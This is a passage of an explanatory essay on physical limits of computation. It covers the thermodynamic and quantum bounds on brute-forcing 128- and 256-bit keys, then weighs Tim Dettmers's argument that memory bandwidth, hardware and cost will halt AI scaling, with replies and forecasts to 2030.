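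One commenter on the 2009 post pointed out that an ordinary binary counter often changes several bits in one step, as when 0111 becomes 1000. Another replied that the computer could count in a Gray code, an ordering in which neighbouring numbers differ by a single bit. A third cited the Planck time, about 5 × 10^-44 seconds, which many physicists regard as the shortest meaningful interval. If no step can be quicker than that, one counter manages at most about 2^169 steps a year, so using all the energy from the year of sunlight would require several hundred thousand counters running side by side. Schneier admitted that he had not considered the clock speed and said he would be happy for someone to update the physics.

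### Why erasing a bit gives off heat

Schneier assumes that his computer must use energy every time it changes a bit. Rolf Landauer had argued more narrowly, in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), that a computer must give off heat when it performs an operation that loses information, meaning one whose input cannot be determined from its output. Erasure is the simplest example, since a memory cell that reads 0 afterwards could have held either a 0 or a 1 before.

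Charles Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, explains why losing information has this cost. With the arithmetic filled in, the argument runs:

1. Treat the computer and everything around it as one closed system. Under the basic laws of motion, two different states of such a system never turn into the same state.
2. Erasure sets a bit to 0 whether it was 0 or 1, so two different states of the memory become one.
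3. The difference between them must therefore survive outside the memory, for instance in the random motion of nearby molecules.
4. Those molecules now need twice as many possible arrangements as before. Entropy is k ln W, where W is the number of possible arrangements, so doubling W adds k ln 2.
5. Adding k ln 2 of entropy to surroundings at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of heat.

This is the Landauer limit. At a room temperature of 300 kelvins it is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. That is about 30% lower than the kT that Schneier used, which doesn't change his conclusion. More importantly, the limit applies only to lost information. Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), notes that the mathematician John von Neumann was wrong to speculate in the 1950s that every logical operation must give off kT ln 2 of heat. The operation NOT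 turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone can recover the input from the output, and in principle it need not produce any heat. The operation AND gives 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so no one can tell from a 0 which input produced it.

Not everyone accepts Landauer's reasoning. A critical essay in Inference (2019) describes the link between logic and heat as Landauer's speculation. Bennett answers several objections, including one from the philosophers John Earman and John Norton, who described a program that seemed to reset a memory without producing heat elsewhere. Bennett replied that two branches of their program lead back to the same instruction, where the computer no longer has a record of which branch it took and so loses a bit.

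He thinks more highly of their objection that the principle follows from the second law of thermodynamics and adds nothing to it. But this objection doesn't weaken the argument about keys, because a limit that follows from the second law is as secure as that law. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle* (2012), by Antoine Bérut and colleagues, also provides direct evidence. They used a laser to hold a tiny glass bead in one of two positions, which served as a one-bit memory. When they erased the bit more and more slowly, the average heat released fell towards kT ln 2 and levelled off there.

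### Energy for 128 and 256 bits

Suppose an attacker's computer erases one bit for each key it tries. This assumption favors the attacker, because a single trial with the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher of this kind, takes thousands of operations. The figures below are for a search of every possible key. On average, the attacker finds a random key after trying half of them, which is equivalent to shortening the key by one bit.

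A 128-bit key has 2^128, or 3.4 × 10^38, possible values. A machine that had tried 10^18 keys a second since the Big Bang, 4.35 × 10^17 seconds ago, would have tested about one in 780 of them. But neither the energy nor the time needed makes the search physically impossible. Erasing one bit per key at room temperature takes only 9.8 × 10^17 joules, or about 270 terawatt-hours, which is less than 1% of the electricity the world generates in a year. About eleven trillion such machines could try every key in a year.

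A 128-bit key is safe from brute force because real hardware is nowhere near the Landauer limit. Bitcoin miners, who run the largest brute-force search in the world, together make roughly 10^21 guesses a second. An efficient mining machine uses around 15 trillionths of a joule per guess, about five billion times the Landauer limit. At that energy per guess, a full 128-bit search would take 5 × 10^27 joules, or about eight million years of humanity's present energy use. Replying to a reader, Schneier called 128-bit searches on ordinary computers "impossible". Thermodynamics would allow them, but they are far from feasible in practice.

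A 256-bit key has 1.2 × 10^77 possible values, so erasing one bit per key at the same minimum energy would take 3.3 × 10^56 joules. The Sun has a mass of 2.0 × 10^30 kilograms and will turn less than a thousandth of it into light over its whole life. If an attacker could turn all of that mass into energy, E = mc^2 gives 1.8 × 10^47 joules, so the search would consume 1.9 billion Suns.

The stars of the Milky Way together have roughly thirty times the mass of 1.9 billion Suns, so enough energy to search all 256-bit keys does exist. The minimum energy exceeds the mass-energy of all the ordinary matter in the observable universe only when keys are slightly longer than 300 bits. But as long as the computer erases a bit for every key, we can be very confident that nobody in this solar system could obtain the energy needed for 256-bit keys.

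### How fast matter can compute

A computer that erased nothing would still have a maximum speed. In *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962), Hans Bremermann conjectured that no system, living or man-made, can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits a second per gram of its mass. This limit is close to the mass-energy of a gram divided by Planck's constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects. Lloyd reports that critics faulted the reasoning behind such limits, partly for misinterpreting the quantum relation between energy and time.

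Margolus and Levitin (1998), in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved a limit of this kind on how soon a physical system can reach a state that a measurement could distinguish with certainty from its starting state. Physicists call two such states orthogonal. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, explain that moving from one orthogonal state to another can count as the elementary step of a computation, such as flipping a bit.

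The proof is short. Quantum mechanics describes any state as a combination of parts with definite energies E_1, E_2 and so on, in proportions p_1, p_2 and so on that add up to 1. Each part rotates like the hand of a clock, at a rate proportional to its energy. After a time t, the overlap between the new state and the old one is

S(t) = Σ p_n e^(−2πi E_n t/h),

and the two states are orthogonal when S(t) = 0. For any x that is not negative, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to each part and adding up gives

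Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S,

where Re S and Im S are the real and imaginary parts of the overlap and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level. When S is zero, both parts vanish, which leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h. Hence t cannot be less than h/4E.

The proof does not depend on transistors or any other component, so the limit holds for every design. This limit is the rate for a system flipping between two states. A system that passes through a long series of different states can go only half as fast, at 2E/h steps a second, so adding one joule to a computer can never speed it up by more than about 3 × 10^33 operations a second. An older limit, based on the spread of a system's energy instead of the average, seemed to allow a system with little energy but a very wide spread to run arbitrarily fast, and Margolus and Levitin ruled that out.

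Lloyd applied the faster rate to a one-kilogram computer that uses all of its mass-energy for computing, and calculated that it could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Dividing the work among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each processor gets less of the energy and runs proportionally slower. Lloyd did not expect anyone to build such a machine. Its memory would be a plasma at several hundred million degrees, which he compared to a thermonuclear explosion.

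These limits do very little to protect a 256-bit key. A computer with the mass of the Sun, working at Lloyd's rate, could perform 1.1 × 10^81 operations a second. At one operation per key, it could try all 1.2 × 10^77 keys in a tenth of a millisecond. At 100,000 operations per key, it would need about eleven seconds. Lloyd also considered a less extreme machine made of ordinary matter, in which each atomic nucleus stores a bit and each bit takes part in 10^15 operations a second. This gives about 10^40 operations a second per kilogram, so a machine of this kind with the Sun's mass would take 67 days at one operation per key. Brute force suits a machine of this size because its parts can search separate ranges of keys without exchanging messages until one finds the key.

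The speed limit concerns the energy a computer contains, whereas the Landauer limit concerns the heat it gives off. Lloyd notes in *Computational capacity of the universe* (2001) that a computer must invest energy to flip a bit but need not dissipate it. A computer with the mass of a star is therefore more than fast enough for a 256-bit search, but if it erases a bit for each key, it runs out of energy after trying about one two-billionth of the keys.

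The speed limit becomes an obstacle for much longer keys. In the same paper, Lloyd estimated how many operations all the matter in the observable universe could have performed since the Big Bang. He multiplied the energy density of matter, ρc^2, by the volume c^3t^3, where ρ is the density of matter and t is the age of the universe. He then divided this energy by ħ (Planck's constant divided by 2π) to get a rate of operations, and multiplied the rate by t to get a total of ρc^5t^4/ħ, or about 10^120 operations. He ignored small factors such as 2 and π, so the exponent is approximate.

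A 512-bit key has 1.3 × 10^154 candidates, about 10^34 times Lloyd's total to date. Even if the whole observable universe had been a computer from the start and had tried one key per operation, it would have tested a negligible share of them by now. The number of candidates exceeds Lloyd's total once keys are longer than about 400 bits. In Lloyd's model, where matter dominates, the total grows as the square of the universe's age, so the universe would have to become about 10^17 times older to try every 512-bit key.

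### Computing without erasing

In *septillion operations per second*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Ian Goldberg (2001) objected that Schneier's explanation "isn't correct" because reversible computing uses less energy than the limit Schneier proposes. Goldberg was right about the physics. A reversible computer performs only operations whose outputs determine their inputs, so it never loses information and the Landauer limit sets no minimum on its energy use.

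Such a computer could save everything that an ordinary computer throws away, but its memory would fill up with leftovers, and erasing those would produce the heat after all. In *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (1973), Bennett found a way to clear them without erasing information. The computer first does the calculation and keeps a record of every step. It then copies the answer onto blank memory, which loses no information. Then it runs the calculation backwards, which undoes the record step by step until only the original input and the copied answer remain. Bennett estimated that this would take about twice as many steps and, for long jobs, a large amount of temporary storage.

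Key search needs little extra storage. The computer can test one key, note whether it fits, run the test backwards to clear its workspace, and move on to the next key. Adding one to a counter is also reversible, since subtracting one undoes it. The memory therefore only has to hold the record of a single trial, however many keys there are, and in principle there is no minimum amount of energy the search must use. This removes the physical basis of Schneier's conclusion, unless something else forces the computer to erase information.

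Even a reversible computer must erase information when it corrects errors. Lloyd puts the energy this dissipates at kT ln 2 for each faulty bit, where T is the temperature of the surroundings. His one-kilogram computer would have to make fewer than one error in ten billion operations to avoid overheating, and even then it would give off 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun. If a reversible machine in the cold of space searched for a 256-bit key at that error rate, using one operation per key, correcting its errors would take 3 × 10^44 joules, about two and a half times what the Sun gives off in ten billion years. To run on the Sun's output for one year, it could make no more than about four errors in 10^21 operations. No known law sets a minimum error rate, so achieving this is an engineering problem, though an extreme one.

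Friction is the other difficulty. In most of the designs Bennett discusses, the heat from each step approaches zero only as the machine's speed does. An attacker could make up for the lost time with more hardware. Two machines at half speed can split a search and finish it in the same time as one at full speed, and if the heat per step is proportional to speed, they give off half as much heat in total. Bennett also describes idealised machines that lose no energy at any speed, but they work only in complete isolation from outside disturbance.

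Bennett (1982) observed in *The Thermodynamics of Computation* that existing electronic computers gave off vastly more than kT of heat per operation, partly to gain speed and keep their signals uniform. Some natural processes, such as the copying of DNA into RNA by enzymes, come much closer to the ideal, he noted. When May replied to Mott in 1996, he named reversible computing as a theoretical way round Schneier's limit but was sceptical that anyone could make it work. About a decade later, *Introduction to Reversible Computing*, by the engineer Michael Frank, reported dramatic progress in design but still listed the lack of fast, cheap switches with low enough losses among the main obstacles. May's doubt concerns engineering, so it supports a forecast that reversible key search won't happen soon, but not the claim that thermodynamics forbids it.

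### Colder surroundings

The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so a computer that does erase bits can save energy by working somewhere cold. Moving from a room at 300 kelvins to outer space at 2.7 kelvins reduces the minimum energy per erased bit by a factor of 110. Adding seven bits to the key would more than cancel this saving. A 256-bit search would still consume 17 million Suns, down from 1.9 billion. Refrigerating the computer does not help, because it takes energy to push the heat out into the same surroundings.

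The figure of 1.9 billion Suns depends on the present temperature of the universe, and an attacker who waited for the universe to cool would need far less energy. The expansion of the universe is cooling the background radiation, and if the expansion keeps accelerating as it does now, theory puts the lowest temperature at around 2 × 10^-30 kelvins. At that temperature, erasing one bit for each 256-bit key would take roughly 2 × 10^24 joules, which the Sun gives off in under a hundredth of a second. However, the wait would be more than a trillion years, and a computer that cold could shed its heat only extremely slowly.

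### Quantum search

Schneier's counter takes one step per key. A quantum computer needs far fewer steps because its memory can hold a combination of many keys. Each key in the combination has an amplitude, a number whose square is the probability that a measurement will give that key. If all the keys have equal amplitudes, measuring is no better than guessing. In 1996 the computer scientist Lov Grover found a way to increase the right key's amplitude.

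Four keys are enough to show how the method works. Each key starts with an amplitude of 1/2, so a measurement would give the right key with probability 1/4. The computer tests all four together and flips the sign of the right key's amplitude, making it −1/2. The average of the four is now 1/4. The computer then reflects each amplitude about that average, moving it the same distance to the other side. The right key goes from −1/2 to 1, and the other three go from 1/2 to 0. A measurement now gives the right key with certainty after a single test, while an ordinary computer might need three.

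With N keys, each round at first raises the right key's amplitude by about 2/√N, and the attacker is nearly certain to find the key after about (π/4)√N rounds. The attacker must stop then, because further rounds shrink the amplitude again. For a 256-bit key this means about 2.7 × 10^38 rounds, close to 2^128. Grover's algorithm therefore halves the effective length of a key.

Zalka (2008), in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal*, proved that no quantum algorithm can improve on this. For any number of tests up to about (π/4)√N, Grover's method gives the highest possible chance of success. The proof assumes that the attacker can only test keys and cannot look inside the test for a shortcut. According to *Asymptotic bounds on quantum partial search algorithm and its applications to parallel search* (2026), the proof still stands, and a faster search requires changing the problem.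 One option is to search for only part of the key, such as its first few bits. A quantum computer can do that in fewer tests, but the straightforward way of using this method on many machines does no better than existing parallel versions of Grover's search.

Zalka also proved that using S machines speeds up Grover's algorithm by a factor of only √S. A hundred machines finish 10 times sooner than one, compared with 100 times sooner in an ordinary search, because each machine searches a hundredth of the keys and the time it takes depends on the square root of the number of keys. At a billion rounds a second, a generous speed given that each round includes a full run of the cipher, one quantum computer would take about 460 years to find a 128-bit key. To finish in one year, the attacker would need 460 × 460, or more than 210,000, such machines.

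Energy is a much smaller obstacle to a quantum search than to a classical one. The rounds are reversible, so the Landauer limit applies only to error correction and other erasure of data. If the computer erased one bit per round at room temperature, a 256-bit search would need about 210 terawatt-hours, compared with the energy of 1.9 billion Suns for a classical search. Schneier's thermodynamic argument therefore does not prove his 2009 claim that even "a mythical quantum computer" could not search so many keys, though the claim may well be true.

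The time required is a better reason to agree with him. One machine performing a billion rounds a second would need 8.5 × 10^21 years for a 256-bit key. Finishing in a century would take about 7 × 10^39 machines. At one gram each, they would weigh as much as 3.6 million Suns. Faster machines would change these numbers, and nobody has shown that a billion rounds a second is close to the physical maximum.

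Grover's algorithm also weakens the comparison with the whole universe. A quantum search for a 512-bit key takes about 9 × 10^76 rounds, far below Lloyd's 10^120 operations. The number of rounds would exceed his total only for keys of about 800 bits or more. Even so, one machine performing a round in every Planck time would need more than 10^26 years to search for a 512-bit key.

### What the bound assumes

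Schneier's argument holds for an exhaustive search by a computer that loses at least one bit of information for every key it tries, in surroundings no colder than space is today. Under those assumptions, the conservation of energy and the second law of thermodynamics rule out a 256-bit search using only the resources of the solar system, whatever hardware anyone invents. Relaxing the assumptions changes the minimum energy enormously:

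| How the computer searches for a 256-bit key | Least energy given off as heat |
|---|---|
| Erases one bit per key at 300 K | 3.3 × 10^56 joules |
| Erases one bit per key at 2.7 K | 3.0 × 10^54 joules |
| Reversible, one error per ten billion keys, at 2.7 K | 3.0 × 10^44 joules |
| Reversible, no errors or friction | No known minimum |
| Grover's algorithm, erasing one bit per round at 300 K | 7.7 × 10^17 joules |

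The argument also assumes that the key is random and that the attacker has no better method than trying keys. Thermodynamics cannot guarantee either assumption, and a flaw in the cipher could let an attacker skip the search.

Government agencies base their advice about quantum computers on the time and cost of an attack, and they do not treat 128-bit keys as obsolete. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the standard for AES, approves keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. In a November 2024 draft plan for moving to quantum-resistant cryptography, NIST did not expect to have to replace its standards for ciphers like AES. It has also advised that Grover's algorithm will probably give attackers little or no advantage against AES, and that 128-bit keys should remain secure for decades. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised in 2023 that such ciphers can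 stay in use with keys of at least 128 bits.

The US National Security Agency is stricter. Rules it announced in 2022 require AES with 256-bit keys for systems that handle classified or other sensitive national security information. All three agencies are far more worried about public-key systems such as RSA, which a large quantum computer could break without searching through the keys.

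## The case that hardware and cost will stop AI

Tim Dettmers, in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), also starts from the fact that computers are physical machines, but the limits he describes are much closer than those that protect a 256-bit key. He expected scaling to remain useful for one more year, perhaps two. Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computation, and AI developers have relied on it for most of the past decade.

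Dettmers is an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI. He became known for his work on quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. He considers AI useful. A month after the essay, he urged readers to use AI agents or be left behind, and disclosed that a model had written more than 95% of the essay's text from his dictated remarks.

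### Dettmers's argument

Dettmers defines a true AGI as one that can do everything a person can, including economically useful physical work. He complains that people in the San Francisco Bay Area who expect AGI within a few years leave physical tasks out of their definition. He also expects robots to have little impact. Factories already use specialized machines that a general-purpose robot could not match. Elsewhere, robots would have to learn from data about the physical world, which is expensive to collect. He thinks most of the remaining tasks are not worth automating, such as unloading his dishwasher, which takes him two minutes.

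These are claims about cost, and they fit badly with his definition of AGI. Dettmers includes physical work because it makes up a large part of the economy, but then says that the tasks robots still cannot do are economically unimportant. If he is right about those tasks, a machine that failed at them would lack little of economic value. Under his definition, an AI could also match people at every desk job without counting as AGI, so the claim in his title could turn out true even if most forecasters would say AGI had arrived.

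The rest of Dettmers's argument is about computers, which have to bring pieces of data together and then combine them. Smaller transistors have made the combining very efficient, but the data still has to travel across the chip or from a separate memory chip, and moving it improves more slowly. Dettmers says designers could easily put far more arithmetic units on a chip than its memory could supply with data.

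Dettmers adds that steady progress generally needs exponentially growing resources. If each equal step of improvement takes ten times the computation of the last, four steps take 10,000 times as much. For years, better graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation, met much of this demand. Dettmers says that GPU performance per cost peaked around 2018 and that manufacturers have since relied on one-time gains, such as adding circuits designed for AI arithmetic and moving from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then 4-bit ones. When such gains run out, developers can meet exponential demand only by spending exponentially more, which he expects to become physically infeasible within a year or two. He also expects engineers to run out of improvements to racks, the cabinets in which many chips work together, in 2026 or 2027.

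Dettmers rejects the idea of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, for the same reason. Those who predict it expect an AI to improve its own design, then use the better design to improve itself again. He replies that such an AI would face the same diminishing returns as human engineers, and that it could not speed up the slow work of developing, manufacturing and testing new memory chips.

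### The memory bottleneck

An example shows why moving data matters so much. Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and read about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes a second from the memory beside it. Suppose it runs a language model with 30 billion parameters, the numbers that hold what the model has learned. At two bytes each, the parameters fill 60 gigabytes. To produce one token (a word or part of a word), the chip has to read every parameter and do two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition.

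| Step | Amount | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the parameters | 60 billion bytes | 18 milliseconds |
| Doing the arithmetic | 60 billion operations | 0.06 milliseconds |

The arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time, so a chip with ten times as many would produce the token hardly any sooner.

The usual remedy is batching, which means serving many people at once. The chip reads each parameter once and uses it for every user's next token, so with about 300 users the arithmetic also takes 18 milliseconds and the circuits are fully used. Batching works less well for long conversations, because the chip has to store and read separate data for each user. Dettmers points out that batching favours companies with many customers, though he thinks better software could let small operators run a model just as efficiently.

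Moving data also uses more energy than arithmetic. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that a 16-bit operation uses about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules) and that reading one bit from external memory uses about 5,000 femtojoules. Fetching one 16-bit number takes about 80,000 femtojoules, more than 500 times the energy of one operation.

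Dettmers overstates some details. He says that memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area, leaving a trivial share for computation. In lecture slides from 2026, the computer architect John Hennessy shows Google's TPU v2, an AI chip from 2017, with 44% of its area for memory and 39% for computation. Later chips may be closer to Dettmers's description. He also says that the cost of moving data grows with the square of the distance. This is true of the delay in a plain wire, because doubling the wire's length doubles both its resistance and the charge needed to change its voltage. Engineers avoid most of that delay by placing amplifiers along the wire, which makes the delay proportional to length. The energy needed is proportional to length with or without amplifiers.

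### Which parts are physics

Ho and colleagues calculate that light travels 16 centimetres in one clock cycle of an H100, so no invention can make a memory chip one metre away return data in fewer than 12 cycles. But physics doesn't require the memory to be that far away. Designers can stack it on top of the processor, or do some of the arithmetic inside the memory. Most of Dettmers's claims combine a physical fact with a judgment about what engineers can do or what customers will pay for.

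| Dettmers's claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Data from farther away takes longer to arrive | Physical, since no signal outruns light |
| Memory will hold back any further gain in arithmetic | Engineering, since it depends on how designers arrange the chip |
| The transformer, the design behind most language models, is close to physically optimal | Unproved, since he gives no lower bound that covers other designs |
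| GPU performance per cost has peaked | Engineering and economic |
| Robots for the remaining physical tasks are not worth building | Economic |
| Useful scaling has one or two years left | A forecast of a date |

Dettmers also compared computers with brains in a 2015 blog post, *The Brain vs Deep Learning*. He estimated that a human brain does at least 10^21 operations a second and concluded that runaway growth in machine intelligence was nowhere near. In a later comment, posted as tim_dettmers on the site GreaterWrong, he wrote that the brain packs its computation many orders of magnitude more densely than any classical computer people will ever be able to design, and uses about 20 watts. He argued that silicon that dense would overheat, and that manufacturers lost so many chips when they stacked memory in layers that it was barely worth doing.

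Heat is still a serious obstacle to dense chips, but stacked memory has become standard in AI hardware, and Dettmers's 2025 essay lists it among the gains GPUs have already made. The brain shows that such density is physically possible, but a data centre can be less dense because it doesn't have to fit inside a skull. If Dettmers's 2015 estimate of the brain's computing power is right, a million H100s could match its raw arithmetic. They would use about 700 megawatts, or 35 million times as much power as the brain, and at $30,000 each they would cost $30 billion. That is extremely inefficient, but the largest technology companies could pay for it.

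In the 2025 essay, Dettmers argues that human intelligence has reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support two larger brains. Even if he is right about human biology, this is weak evidence about the limits of machines, which get their energy from power stations.

### Have chips stopped improving?

Dettmers claims that GPU performance per dollar peaked in 2018. The leading GPU that year, Nvidia's V100, did about 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and cost roughly $10,000. The H100, which was selling for $30,000 in August 2023 according to Ho and colleagues, was eight times as fast for three times the price, so a dollar bought about 2.7 times as much arithmetic. But the speed at which the chip could read its memory rose only from 0.9 to 3.35 terabytes a second, or about a quarter more per dollar. These figures contradict Dettmers's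 claim as he words it, but they support his explanation that memory has lagged.

They also show slower progress than the long-run average. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report by Google DeepMind researchers, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) say that the computation a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. At that rate, it would have grown 7.6-fold in five years, roughly the time between the two chips. Counting the H100's 8-bit operations, which run twice as fast, raises its gain to 5.3-fold, but Dettmers would call that a one-off improvement. Prices are an imperfect measure of technical progress because they include whatever profit Nvidia can make when chips are scarce.

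Ho and colleagues studied a different measure, the number of operations a chip can do per joule. They wanted to find the limit for CMOS, the technology behind nearly all present processors, and treated the energy of one operation as the sum of two parts:

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V^2

Here Q is the energy lost each time a transistor switches, and N is the number that switch, with one wire charged for each. C is the capacitance of the wire per metre (how much charge it takes per volt), L is the wire's average length and V is the voltage. The authors allowed a wide range for each quantity. For example, they thought the best possible design might switch 30 to 3,000 transistors per operation and run at 0.1 to 0.6 volts. They then drew random values from these ranges many times to see how the total varied.

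Their central estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule for 4-bit numbers. Multiplying numbers four times as long takes about 16 times as much circuitry, so the equivalent for 16-bit numbers is 2.9 × 10^14. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule, which leaves room for roughly a 200-fold improvement. One standard deviation is a factor of five, so the true limit could easily be 40 or 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

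Ho and colleagues cite a study that found GPU efficiency doubling about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 200-fold improvement would come about 21 years after the H100, in the early 2040s. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* gives a similar figure, about a hundredfold, for how much chip technology could still improve within the current paradigm.

Dettmers can fairly reply that Ho and colleagues, who were looking for the highest possible efficiency, considered mainly the short wires inside the arithmetic unit and left out the long trip to external memory, whose energy use concerns him most. Even so, wires limit efficiency more than transistors do in their model. The middle of their range for wires alone allows about a quarter as many operations per joule as the middle of their range for transistors alone. A processor could approach their limit and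 still spend most of its energy fetching data. However, they also excluded several technologies that might reduce the energy needed for fetching, such as optical connections and computing inside the memory, as well as reversible computers, which could avoid the Landauer limit.

### Dan Fu's reply

Dan Fu, who leads low-level GPU programming at the cloud company Together AI, answered Dettmers within days in an essay called *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes the essay as arguing that developers are nowhere near the limits of their existing chips. Leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and the figure is often below 10% when chips run finished models for users.

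DeepSeek's published data are roughly consistent with this. The main training of V3 used about 2.7 million chip-hours, which implies that the chips ran at about 17% of their top speed for 8-bit numbers, or about 35% of their top speed for 16-bit numbers. How much capacity appears unused therefore depends partly on which top speed one chooses, and Dettmers calls a top speed useless if memory cannot supply data fast enough to sustain it.

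Raising the use of their chips from 20% to 100% would give developers five times as much computation from the same hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs grow about fourfold a year, so even perfect use would supply only about 14 months of growth at that rate. Developers can also make this gain only once, like the move to shorter numbers.

There is more room for improvement when models are answering users, but the memory bottleneck accounts for part of it. In the example of the 30-billion-parameter model, a chip serving one user does less than 1% of the arithmetic it could. Software can't make the memory faster, but programmers can group users together or have the chip read less data. Fu and Dettmers disagree mainly about how much of this idle capacity software can use.

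Fu also argued that the models people use reflect older hardware, because companies need time to install new chips, train a model on them and release it. DeepSeek trained V3, which it released in December 2024, on a version of a chip that Nvidia had announced in 2022. Fu pointed out that clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest GPUs had not yet had much effect on the models people could use. This is a strong objection to Dettmers's remark that scaling had brought unimpressive improvements in 2025, because no one could judge from those models what the newest machines would do.

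Fu also expects gains from training with 4-bit numbers. Dettmers treats 4-bit precision as the limit, but training with it was still new when he wrote. In 2025 Nvidia's researchers trained a model mostly in 4-bit precision, finished the run in 16-bit, and matched the results of training in 16-bit throughout. Much of that gain was still available to developers of the largest models.

Fu and Dettmers debated in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?*. Fu said AI agents had become good enough to help write GPU programs, which he considers some of the hardest programming. If so, AI can help recover some of the capacity he says developers waste. Dettmers agreed that people should use agents widely. Their views conflict less than the titles of their pieces do, because Fu is mostly defending generally useful AI, while Dettmers counts AI as AGI only if it can also do physical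 work.

### Power, chips and money to 2030

Higher spending has contributed more than better chips to the growth in training computation. In Genewein and colleagues' figures, investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade, while the computation each dollar buys has grown 1.5-fold a year. Together, these amount to growth of a little under fourfold a year.

Suppose the largest training run costs $1 billion today and developers want to use four times as much computation each year. After five years, the largest run would need 1,024 times as much. It would cost about $135 billion if chips keep improving at the usual rate, and about $1 trillion if they stop improving today, as Dettmers more or less expects. Without better chips, though, developers would reach $135 billion after about three and a half years, only a year and a half earlier than with them. A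 halt in hardware progress would make developers reach the limit of what they can afford sooner, but exponential growth in spending would soon take them there anyway.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about threefold a year, which lowers its cost. Combining this with growth in hardware and investment, they get a roughly tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute", which counts efficiency gains as if they were extra hardware. They think this increase could continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, but that progress under current methods may equally reach its limits by then.

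In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla, Tamay Besiroglu, Ben Cottier and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI examined the physical supplies a training run needs. They concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times as many as they estimated for OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. They expected electricity to be the tightest constraint. A single data-centre site might draw one to five gigawatts by then, and a developer could go further by spreading a run over several sites. Chip production would allow a run about four or five times larger than electricity would. They noted that such a run would also require a company willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

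These limits on how quickly people can build things are a form of practical infeasibility. Politics can matter as much as engineering. On 1 November 2026 SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, described the American data-centre construction planned for 2027 as largely locked in. It was less sure about 2028 and named a prolonged freeze on permits in Texas as the biggest risk.

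### An earlier forecast of the cost

Neil Thompson, Kristjan Greenewald, Keeheon Lee and colleagues made a similar argument in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020). They collected 1,058 research papers and compared how much computation different systems had used with how well they performed. On ImageNet, a test in which a program has to name the main object in a photograph, the best systems then got 11.5% of the pictures wrong. By extending the trend, they estimated that reducing the error to 5% would cost about $100 billion, and reducing it to 1% would cost about 10^20 dollars, roughly a million times the world's annual economic output. They concluded that progress along current lines was becoming unsustainable and that further progress would need much more efficient methods.

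Two years later, Google researchers reported a model called CoCa with an error of 9.0%. Training it took about five days on 2,048 of Google's AI chips, which would have cost around $800,000 at the company's public rental prices. Interpolating between the 2020 paper's estimates for 11.5% and 5% gives a cost of roughly $30 million for an error of 9%. The comparison is rough, because the paper rounded its costs to powers of ten and the $800,000 leaves out salaries and failed experiments, but the improvement was clearly much cheaper than the trend implied.

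Nobody spent $100 billion to reach a 5% error rate on ImageNet, and the target soon mattered less. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller estimated that about 6% of the labels in ImageNet's standard test set were wrong, so a lower error rate no longer clearly meant a better system. Thompson and colleagues were right that developers would use far more computation, but they overestimated the price of a particular result because researchers found more efficient methods, as they had said would be necessary. Genewein and colleagues report that prices for language models have also kept falling, with the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score dropping between fivefold and thirteenfold a year since 2023, depending on the study.

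### Dettmers's dates

Dettmers published his essay on 10 December 2025, so his shorter window for useful scaling closes in December 2026 and his longer one in December 2027. Both were still open at the end of November 2026.

He had also suggested that people might see no more meaningful improvements after Google's Gemini model. That now looks wrong. Genewein and colleagues list several AI results from 2026, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. They also mention a system that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted fixes.

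Dettmers's claim about scaling is harder to judge from these results. Developers can improve a model by making it larger, but also by training it better or letting it compute for longer before it answers, and Dettmers accepted that research and software might still bring progress. Genewein and colleagues say that such work is possible today only with a great deal of money and computing power, which fits his view that further gains are expensive. The results are all in mathematics and software, so they have no bearing on whether AI can do the physical work in his definition of AGI.

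Hardware gives less support to Dettmers's dates. If SemiAnalysis is right about 2027, developers will have much more computing power at the end of his longer window than they had when he wrote, and bigger training runs will still be physically feasible. He could still be right that bigger runs are a poor investment. To test that, a developer would have to train models of different sizes by the same method and compare the improvement with the extra cost.

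## The case that mathematics rules out human-level AI

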